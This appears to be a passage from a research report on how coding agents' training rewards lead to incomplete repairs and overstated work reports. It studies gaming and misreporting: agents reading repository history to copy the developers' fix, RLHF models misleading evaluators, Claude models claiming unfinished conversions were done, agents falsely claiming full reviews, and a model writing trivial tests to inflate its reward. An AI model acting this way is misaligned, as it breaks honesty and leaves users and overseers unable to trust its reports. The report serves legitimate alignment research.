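One of the three kinds of attempt fails the invoice test, and two fail each of the other tests, so the tests' weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. With the pass-or-fail reward, all the attempts score the same, so the agent learns nothing. *CodeLift* ranks the most thorough attempt first. It ranks the one-line patch below doing nothing, because the patch fixes the easiest problem and breaks the export. This ranking addresses a problem with the pass-or-fail reward, which can't reinforce complete repairs until the agent has made one.

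A 30-billion-parameter model trained with this method solved 38.30 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.63 percent when trained with a pass-or-fail reward. On the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, it solved 20.16 percent, compared with 16.54 percent. The full method also scores the code at intermediate points in each attempt. The weighting alone accounts for 1.20 points of the gain on SWE-bench Verified and 3.34 points on SWE-bench Pro.

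Problems in SWE-bench Pro more often require changes to several files, so the larger gain there is what we'd expect if the weighting encouraged more thorough repairs. This is only weak evidence, because each method had a single training run and the benchmarks again count passing patches. The method also can't help with anything the tests leave out. If nobody had written a refund test, the third attempt in the table would score the same as the one-line patch.

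### Training as a cause

In the two studies that checked, wrong patches that pass weak tests did not become more common as training went on. They should have if the tests were teaching agents to write them. In the SWE-Gym study, the extra tests rejected about 19 percent of the passing patches on the strengthened tasks throughout ordinary training. In the study of short Python exercises, the false positive rate was already at its long-run level in the first training steps, and the untrained models wrote the same wrong programs.

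In those settings, the errors came from the models' earlier training or from problems that were too hard, not from reinforcement learning. The weak tests allowed the errors to continue. A better reward might have corrected them, so the reward is still partly responsible, but that is a weaker claim than saying that training teaches agents to leave repairs unfinished.

Other evidence shows that reinforcement learning can quickly spread a shortcut that works on almost every task. In one *Arctic-SWE* run, the agent's working copy still contained the project's later history, including the developers' fix. The share of attempts that used commands that could read that history rose from about 5 percent at step 10 to 99 percent by step 200. This is cheating rather than surface repair, but it arose under the same kind of training.

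Each false positive in the other two studies works on only one task, which is probably why they didn't spread. An agent learns little about the next program from a patch that ignores missing data in this one. Surface repair could be more like the history trick, because an agent that stops as soon as the reported fault is gone will pass the tests on many different tasks. Training could therefore reinforce that habit even while the number of task-specific errors stays flat. The experiments didn't look for such a habit.

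Test rewards may also make agents more thorough. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to change an existing codebase, and hidden tests checked both the requested change and the existing behavior. Compared with the original model on the same tasks, the trained model implemented the whole specification and kept track of what had to keep working. The researchers say the tasks and the reward favored both habits. They didn't train a version with weaker tests, so we can't tell how much the quality of the tests contributed.

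The *Arctic-SWE* comparison is the best evidence so far that weak training tests produce a worse repair agent, and it makes it plausible that they also make repairs less complete. Testing this directly would require training some agents with tests that detect a particular kind of consequence, such as a second copy of a fault, and others with tests that miss it, then measuring how often each group handles that consequence in new code.

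## Diffs as a training target and as what reviewers see

During training, developers can reward a model for writing diffs that resemble the ones people merged. Later, a reviewer may decide from the diff alone whether to accept the agent's work. In both cases, the diff doesn't show a change that somebody should have made but didn't.

### Rewarding resemblance to the developers' patch

The simplest way to train on diffs is imitation, where the model learns to predict the text of merged changes. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Meta, instead used merged changes to compute a reward. Because the reward only compares the text of the model's change with the text of the merged one, the team could pick training problems from about 11 million pull requests without running any of the projects.

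The model receives an issue and the full text of several files, and writes its edits. The reward is:

- −1 if the edits are in the wrong format
- 2*M*/*T* otherwise

*T* is the combined length of the agent's patch and the reference patch, and *M* is the length of the matching text that appears in the same order in both. Identical patches score 1, and patches with nothing in common score 0.

A version of Llama 3.3 trained this way resolved 41.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified, which in February 2025 was the best result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. To get this score, it wrote 500 patches for each problem and used tests to help choose one. It solved 34.8 percent when given the right files and a single attempt, compared with 29.6 percent for a version that learned by imitation from the same pull requests.

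Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The average reward stayed near zero because real patches vary too much for a model to reproduce exactly. The method therefore needs partial credit, but that credit depends on how much of the text matches, regardless of how important each part is.

Suppose the reference patch for the invoice fault has 20 changed lines. Two correct the invoice function, two correct the refund routine, one deletes the line in the export that adds a cent, and 15 rewrite the documentation. The table shows how four patches score against this reference and against one that contains only the one-line fix, which a diff shows as two lines. For simplicity, the scores are based on whole lines instead of characters.

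| Agent's patch | Changed lines | Score against the 20-line reference | Score against the 2-line reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix | 2 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| All the code, no documentation | 5 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Everything except the export | 19 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Everything | 20 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The patch that omits the export line scores 0.97 against the longer reference, even though it makes correct accounts wrong. A patch that gets all the code right but doesn't update the documentation scores only 0.40.

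This reward does penalize large omissions, however. The one-line fix would get full marks from a test on invoice 1042, but it scores 0.18 here. With the shorter reference, the surface repair instead scores higher than the complete one. What the model learns about completeness therefore depends heavily on whether the developers' own change was complete.

### What the merged change leaves out

The reference patches in *SWE-RL* are better than first drafts because they combine every edit up to the merge, including any that reviewers asked for. But they leave out corrections made in later pull requests, so a model can get full reward for reproducing a repair that the developers had to finish afterwards.

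*Investigating and Recommending Co-Changed Entities for JavaScript Programs* (2021) describes a change of this kind in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript. The developers added a function and should have made eight existing functions call it, but they forgot the one that reads files. If that change were the reference patch, correcting the forgotten function as well would make an agent's patch less similar to it.

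Such oversights usually involve only a few files. *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (2026) collects incomplete changes from open-source projects. Developers had overlooked a single file in 49.5 percent of them and five or fewer in 89.4 percent.

Some consequences never appear in a diff. A developer might correct last year's invoice totals by running commands directly on the database, then email the customers who paid the wrong amount. Neither step appears in the merged code that a model learns from. If an agent's patch included a script to correct the totals, the extra text would lower the agent's score.

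A reference patch can also include changes unrelated to the fix. In *PATCHEVAL*, a benchmark of security repairs, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note that developers often mix security fixes with other edits, so the researchers separated them by hand. They also point out that a patch can closely resemble the developers' patch and still leave the flaw open, while a very different patch can be correct.

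How *SWE-RL* presents its problems may also matter. In early experiments, the model saw only the files that the developers had changed, and it learned to edit every file it was given. The researchers then added some relevant files that needed no change, which gave the model practice in leaving files alone. But the model still received every file that needed editing, so it had no reason to search a codebase for a second copy of the fault.

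These are reasons to suspect that diff-based training encourages incomplete repairs, but they aren't direct evidence. *SWE-RL* measured the share of benchmark problems solved. It didn't measure what share of the required follow-up changes the model made, or compare models trained on complete and incomplete reference patches.

### Penalties for large edits

Comparing patches with a short reference already discourages long ones, and developers could also penalize size directly. *PATCHEVAL* describes a good security patch as one that changes only what is necessary but still removes the flaw. A size penalty addresses only the first requirement.

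Suppose a patch earns 1 for passing the test on invoice 1042 and loses 0.01 for each line added or deleted. The one-line fix deletes one line and adds another, so it earns 0.98. If the agent also adds 60 lines of needless validation, it earns 0.38. The penalty discourages that excess, but it also discourages the complete repair, which changes 20 lines and earns 0.80. If a hidden test also covered refunds, the one-line fix would fail and earn −0.02, while the complete repair would still earn 0.80. A size penalty is therefore much safer when the tests cover the consequences that matter.

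The study of over-editing by Goel and colleagues suggests how such a penalty could go wrong. Judged by the tests alone, the human developers' patches contained a larger share of unneeded code than the agents' did, so penalizing everything the tests don't require would cut more from the human patches. Some of that code probably was unnecessary, but some may have handled consequences that no test checked. The study examined finished patches, not agents trained with a penalty, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would reduce needless changes, completeness or both.

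### How well people notice what is missing

A reviewer can point to a wrong line in a diff, but will notice a missing line only if they know or work out what else the change should have included.

In *A human study of fault localization accuracy*, Fry and Weimer (2010) asked people to find faults in Java code from textbooks. The participants were more than five times as accurate at locating an extra statement as at locating a missing one. They were searching short programs, not reviewing diffs, but a reviewer of a diff has the added difficulty of not seeing most of the program.

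Presenting a change more clearly may not help reviewers find more defects. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018), 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed either a large change or the same change split into smaller parts. Those who reviewed the smaller parts looked for more context and reported fewer false positives, but they found no more defects. The experiment covered defects in general, so we can't tell from it whether splitting a change helps reviewers notice omissions.

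One objection is that real reviewers know the code. An experienced maintainer may remember that refunds use a separate routine and ask why the patch doesn't change it. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed the tests, some because they didn't fully solve the problem or broke something else.

Maintainers also seem to pay more attention than agents to incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a supported type. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared the bugs that agents found in 20 projects with 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed. Incomplete input handling made up 18 percent of the maintainers' fixes but 8 percent of the agents' findings. This doesn't show that the maintainers would have noticed these omissions in a diff, though. All of the bugs had reached the main code, and users may have reported many of them.

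An expert's knowledge therefore makes the diff a better check, but only for consequences the expert remembers or looks for. Everyone may have forgotten an export that a former colleague adjusted years ago.

### What model judges miss

Developers increasingly use language models as reviewers. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how well fairly weak models can review a stronger model's work. They collected 154 of GPT-5.4's attempts at SWE-bench tasks, 101 of which had failed the official tests. In 76 of those failures, the patch omitted something, such as a branch or a check.

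One task was to make Django reject values other than true and false in one type of database query. The agent added a check in the right place and a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the check still accepted 1. The diff looks like a careful repair, and a reviewer would have to think of trying 1 to find the problem.

When the reviewing models saw only the diff, they missed most omissions. In a set of nine patches, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27 percent of the defects. Giving the models the full record of the agent's work didn't solve the problem. When also given an organized summary with unverified suggestions about what might be missing, GPT-4.1 caught 91 percent of the defective patches but also rejected 86 percent of the acceptable ones.

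The reviewing models could recognize an omission once someone named it, but they often missed it on their own. The researchers removed one necessary branch from each of 15 correct patches. GPT-4.1 caught 53 percent of these omissions unaided and all of them when told what was missing. Llama's rate rose from 7 to 100 percent.

Guo and colleagues chose weak reviewers on purpose, so newer models may well do better. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) also found that eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, each detected at most 31 percent of the issues that human reviewers raised in 100 pull requests. The benchmark covers all kinds of review comments and doesn't isolate omissions.

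A weak judge can affect training as well as review. If a model that sees only the diff supplies the reward and accepts both a surface repair and a complete one, the agent gets no extra reward for making the complete one.

### AbsenceBench

Models may have a more general difficulty with missing text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list exactly what was missing. The 4,302 problems used poems, sequences of numbers and diffs from pull requests.

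The benchmark's F1 score combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the missing lines that the model listed, and precision is the share of the lines it listed that were missing. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model can't score well by listing everything.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best F1 on pull requests, at only 40.0 percent. When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, each of the three models they tested scored at least 86.2 percent on pull requests. Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions because attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates pieces of text, has no text to attend to where a line was removed. When they put a visible marker at each gap, Claude's pull request score without extended reasoning rose from 35.7 to 64.9 percent.

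A later test complicates this explanation. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco et al., 2026) reran most of the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4, using two prompts.

| Claude Sonnet 4 | Original prompt | More general prompt |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on poems | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| F1 on numbers | 100% | 100% |
| F1 on pull requests | 44.7% | 23.4% |
| Recall on pull requests | 99.9% | 92.6% |
| Precision on pull requests | 28.8% | 13.4% |

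At least for this model, the low F1 came from false alarms. The model found nearly all the missing lines in the pull requests, but it listed an average of 13 or 26 lines when fewer than four were missing.

*AbsenceBench* is also easier than code review in one respect, because the model can compare the shortened text with the complete version, while a reviewer has no complete repair to compare with the patch. A high score would not show that a model can find a forgotten refund routine.

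More recent models still struggle to notice what is missing from pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested whether nine models could recognize that an essential part was no longer visible in an edited image. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 46.9 percent of cases and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 70.1 percent, compared with 97.6 percent for people. Images are very different from code, but the result suggests that newer models still have the problem.

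### Giving reviewers something to check

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges could find errors in notes on conversations between doctors and patients. The researchers corrected each note against a transcript of the conversation, then made flawed copies with one deliberate error each. Eight kinds of judge scored the flawed note below the correct one 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was added or altered information, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was an omitted fact, where chance is 50 percent.

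The researchers then had a model list the important facts in the conversation before seeing the note, and then check the note for each one. This method flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the correct notes. The best of the original judges had flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of the correct ones. A single-prompt version flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions but raised more false alarms. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions.

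A code reviewer could similarly list what a repair has to cover and check the diff against the list. But while the conversation contains every fact that belongs in the medical note, a bug report rarely lists every place that a fault affects, so somebody has to search the program for the rest.

Software can help with that search. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) criticizes traditional review systems for not showing which other code depends on a change, so reviewers rely on intuition and incomplete knowledge. Some experimental tools suggest other places to edit based on which files or functions developers have usually changed together. In the dataset of incomplete changes, such patterns could have identified 69.7 percent of the overlooked files. That calculation used each project's full change history, so a tool running at the time of the original change might have found fewer.

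*GitCF* (2026) explains that tools that rely entirely on these patterns can't recommend code that has never changed together with the code under review. In the invoice example, they would miss the refund routine if nobody had ever edited it alongside the invoice function. CoRec, the tool presented with the Node.js example, also compares the functions themselves, and correctly suggested the one the developers had forgotten. Such a tool might find the refund routine more easily than the nightly export, because the refund routine's code resembles the invoice function.

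Even a tool that found all the affected code wouldn't direct a reviewer to the wrong totals already in the database. These results also measure whether a tool can identify a missing change, not whether reviewers who see the suggestion request that change. If most suggestions are false alarms, reviewers may learn to ignore them.

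## Approval given before the consequences appear

The customer who reported invoice 1042 will probably approve the agent's work as soon as the invoice shows $53.95. The first refund to come out a cent short may be weeks away, and the customer will never see the firm's accounts. Developers who train an agent on this kind of approval reward it before most effects of its repair appear.

### How ratings become a reward

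Training needs far more ratings than people can supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*. A common formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

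Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If raters prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as the reward.

Suppose raters compare the one-line patch with a complete repair, and for each they see the corrected invoice and the agent's summary. Both invoices are right. The summary of the complete repair also mentions changes to the refund routine and the export, and old totals that somebody should check, which some raters may find worrying. If 60 percent of raters prefer the patch's shorter summary, the patch will score about 0.4 higher.

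An agent trained on approval can therefore learn to skip whatever the rater won't see, or to describe unfinished work as finished. The table shows how a customer might react to three versions of the repair.

| Work | Summary | Likely rating today | Likely rating after a refund and a month of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line patch | The fault is fixed | High | Low |
| One-line patch | The invoice is fixed, but refunds, the export and old totals still need attention | Perhaps lower | Higher, if somebody acted on the warning |
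| Complete repair | Lists every change | High, or slightly lower | High |

The two distortions overlap because a complete repair can include a warning about last year's totals. If training discourages an agent from mentioning problems, the agent will leave out the warning.

### An early experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

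The researchers then paid people to judge the answers without knowing whether they came from the model before or after RLHF. For the story questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, and 0 otherwise. They chose two tests because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward agreed with the evaluators' judgments almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

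| | Story questions, specialized reward model | Story questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests when the model had been through RLHF, so reduced effort doesn't explain the extra approval there.

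The programming result is the closest to surface repair because the reward changed the programs themselves. Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on the tests.

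Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers, which for programs meant passing all the tests. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the other models misleading.

### What a later check of the experiment found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for these experiments and found serious problems with the story questions. The program cut each story so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it.

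In a rerun of the version with the general reward model, using a newer model, full stories and some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 percent. With the stories cut again but the newer model kept, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. The original finding therefore depended partly on the model as well as on the missing text.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the missing information as realistic, since human raters can't read everything. That fits the customer with the invoice. But in the experiment, the model being trained couldn't see most of the story either, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly. A coding agent, by contrast, can open the refund routine even if the customer can't.

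The programming result has held up better, though not completely. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations. They agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

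### Rating an answer after seeing its outcome

If early ratings are the problem, developers could collect ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests an easier version, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating.

Their main setting was an online shop. A chatbot could see each product's price and features, but the customer had to ask. The procedure for collecting each rating was:

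1. The customer asks about a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot answers.
2. The customer decides whether to buy one of three products.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. The rater compares two such conversations in light of their outcomes and picks the better one.

Ordinary RLHF skips the third step, so the rater has to predict how useful the answer will be, and the answer itself can influence that prediction. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K resolution gets a higher rating because the customer expects a good purchase. In hindsight simulation, the outcome comes from a model that doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, so a false promise can't improve the outcome.

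Liang and colleagues measured the real value of each purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. With ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose throughout training while real value fell below zero, whereas both rose with hindsight simulation.

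They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people:

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so their immediate ratings didn't reveal that one was causing far more bad purchases. This is good evidence that the timing of ratings matters. However, in training, a language model rather than people played the customer, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes. The chatbots also gave advice and had nothing to repair, so the experiment mainly shows approval distorting what a model reports.

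Hindsight simulation would be harder to apply to the invoice. In the shop, the simulator only had to check whether a product had a listed feature. After a repair, it would have to predict that someone will ask for a refund, that the refund uses separate code, and that the export adds a cent. If it misses these, the surface repair and the complete one will again look equally good. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulation does little harm because the model can't gain by influencing the simulation's errors. That reduces the incentive to make false promises, but it gives the model no incentive to fix what the simulation leaves out.

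The simulator can also go wrong if developers train it on approval. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) cites the case of Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to simulate the output of software tools. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

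Developers can sometimes issue a refund in a test copy of the program instead of simulating one, but somebody still has to think of trying a refund. They could also wait a few weeks and ask the customer again. That would need no foresight, but it would be slow, and by then other changes to the program might make it hard to tell which change caused a problem.

### The argument that models seek apparent success

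In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, argues that current models have learned to make work look successful in general, not just to please a particular rater. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking". He says that on large tasks that are hard to check, models skip the trickier parts, claim to have finished, and play down or leave out what they didn't do.

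One of Greenblatt's examples looks very much like a surface repair. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it again did only part of the job without mentioning the rest.

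In another case, the work may have been an honest failure, and only the report was misleading. A model ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the task was done, although the output showed that the script had failed. When Greenblatt found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the model had already detected the failure.

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. A grader for these tasks, like a weak test, may give the same reward to finished work and to work that only looks finished. He guesses that training rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail, and for keeping quiet about it. He suspects a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning, and doesn't think the models are deliberately plotting.

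He also describes a more ordinary cause. Opus 4.5 often stopped shortly before it ran out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. It may have learned in training that running out of room meant failing the task. That would explain why it stopped early, but not why it didn't say so.

### How strong that argument is

Greenblatt's evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, plus what other users told him. He says his work is unusual because it involves long autonomous runs on very difficult tasks. He expects much less of this behavior in ordinary programming that people supervise closely. Some users told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. He hasn't compared models trained with different graders, so his explanation of the cause remains a hypothesis.

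A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't judge its work accurately. Greenblatt's best answer is that the models usually admit the gap as soon as someone asks. That shows they can recognize it, but the question may help them do so. In the study of reviewers by Guo and colleagues, models overlooked missing code and then recognized it once someone named it. The setup script is stronger evidence, because the model already had the error message. Greenblatt says that for many of his examples it isn't clear whether the model was misaligned or made an innocent mistake.

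He saw about a 70 percent chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that it would virtually disappear, on tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for these two models. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He also thought similar behavior would very likely persist where even experts disagree about what counts as good work.

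Eight months later, the evidence on that forecast is mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI partly credits changes to how it grades answers in reinforcement learning, which fits Greenblatt's explanation. But it also changed the pre-training data, and the flags cover misaligned behavior in general, not just overselling.

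### Measuring the work and the report separately

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) is an attempt to measure the behavior Greenblatt described. The researchers asked agents running twelve models to review every file in a collection, for example to check the security of a billing service, and to describe the scope of their review. The researchers had planted defects in the files. They used the record of each run to see which files the agent had read, and counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line unique to it.

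| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects it failed to report |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Missed some files and said so | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Missed some files and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Missed some files and claimed a full review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents gave a misleading account in 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews, either by claiming to have read everything or by not mentioning that they hadn't. The rate ranged by model from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for the GPT-5.6 model called Luna. The agents that admitted they hadn't read everything missed the most defects, but they gave the user a reason to look further.

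Agents did not report gaps more honestly when their reviews became more thorough. In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers required agents to hand parts of the review to helper agents, and more of the reviews then covered every file. Among the reviews that still missed files, between 83 and 100 percent failed to disclose the gap, depending on the model. More capable models in the same family were not noticeably more honest about incomplete reviews.

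These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead people in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. The tasks were also reviews, so the study doesn't measure how often agents leave a repair incomplete.

Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports, one from each of a random sample of real programming sessions, with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2 percent of the reports. They also studied 339 such claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected. The most common type, with 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was.

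Some of these were surface repairs that the agent reported as finished. One user wanted to choose a domain from a dropdown list instead of typing it. The agent changed one form and, after the build succeeded, reported that all the changes were in place. But the same page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, which still used text boxes. Another agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The new default had no effect because the page explicitly requested 100 results each time.

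In cases like these, the user discovers the problem after the agent has reported success. While users sorted out the disputed claims, 40.3 percent of their messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.9 percent in other sessions. Developers who collected ratings at the end of the session would capture some of that dissatisfaction, but they would still miss any consequence that nobody had noticed yet, such as the invoice export that now adds a cent too much.

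The errors also tend to favor the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If agents were simply bad at judging their work, we would expect some to report failure after succeeding. The numbers are small, though, and overconfidence could produce the same pattern.

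### Rewarding an accurate report

None of these three studies tested whether training caused the misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways it could have. Graders may have given higher scores to convincing claims of success than to honest admissions of a gap. Or the training tasks may have been easy enough that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have rewarded a false report, but the agents would also never have had to learn the difference between finishing and saying they had finished.

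Some direct evidence supports the first explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributes to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting that it had failed. OpenAI reports that this helped, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts of 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have finished.

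A grader that checks the report against the record of the work could reward honesty more directly. Yang and colleagues built such a detector using GPT-6 Astra and their list of common false claims. It caught 87.0 percent of the unfaithful claims in ordinary reports, and 90.9 percent of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model caught only 59.7 percent when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. They haven't trained an agent with the detector, and an agent trained that way might learn to write unfaithful claims that the detector misses.

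An accurate report would help most with consequences that the agent knows about but can't or won't fix, such as last year's invoice totals. It would help less with the refund routine if the agent never looked for it. The agent could truthfully report that it had changed one line and that the test on invoice 1042 passed. A grader checking that report would find nothing false in it, but refunds would still be a cent short.

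## How an agent decides that it has finished

Coding agents usually have to judge for themselves when a repair is complete, because the tests that will grade it are hidden or there are none. Their best evidence is often a test they wrote during the session. If that test covers only the reported symptom, an agent can stop when it passes, even though the fault still causes problems elsewhere.

### A repair session, step by step

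*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the turns of a repair session into locating the relevant code, reproducing the fault, editing, testing, and other work such as installing packages. Developers often tell the agent to work in this order. The short prompt in SWE-agent, a widely used program for running models as coding agents, tells the model to read the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the code and run the script again. The last step in the prompt, which *Beyond Resolution Rates* reprints, is to "Think about edgecases and make sure your fix handles them as well".

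With a prompt like this, the invoice repair might go as follows:

| Step | What the agent does | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Notes that invoice 1042 is a cent short | Refunds, the accounts and old totals, which the customer didn't mention |
| Search | Looks for the code that calculates invoice totals | The refund routine and the export, if they are in other files |
| Reproduce | Writes a script that prints the total for invoice 1042 and gets $53.94 | Everything that the script doesn't run |
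| Edit | Replaces truncation with rounding | The export, which now adds a cent to a correct total |
| Test | Runs the script again and gets $53.95 | Refunds and the export, which no test covers |
| Stop | Submits the patch and reports that the fault is fixed | Old totals and the documentation |

The reproduction step matters most, because it turns a complaint into a result the agent can check. The agent can then treat the fault as fixed once the script prints $53.95. The reminder about edge cases might lead it to try a zero amount or a different tax rate, but those are only more inputs to the same function. To find the export, it would have to check what else depends on that function.

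### When the agent's own test becomes the target

An agent that writes its own tests can make its work easier by writing easy ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a toy case in which training rewarded this. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Then Gemini wrote the code and earned up to 1 more point, depending on how many of its own tests the code passed.

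Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the rewards from both. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct and demanding | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The easy tests earn more reward in total, so the model in the experiment learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. For example, all the tests might have the same right answer, so code that always returned that answer would pass. The model earned a high reward during training, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests.

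The paper's alternative method, also called MONA, credits each step only with its own reward. Easy and demanding tests then both earn 1.0, so the model gains nothing from making the second step easier. Models trained this way earned less reward during training but wrote code that did much better on the separate tests. Nobody scored coverage in this experiment, so the method gave the model no added reason to write broad tests. It also doesn't stop the model from cheating within a single step, for instance by writing code that lists the expected answers.

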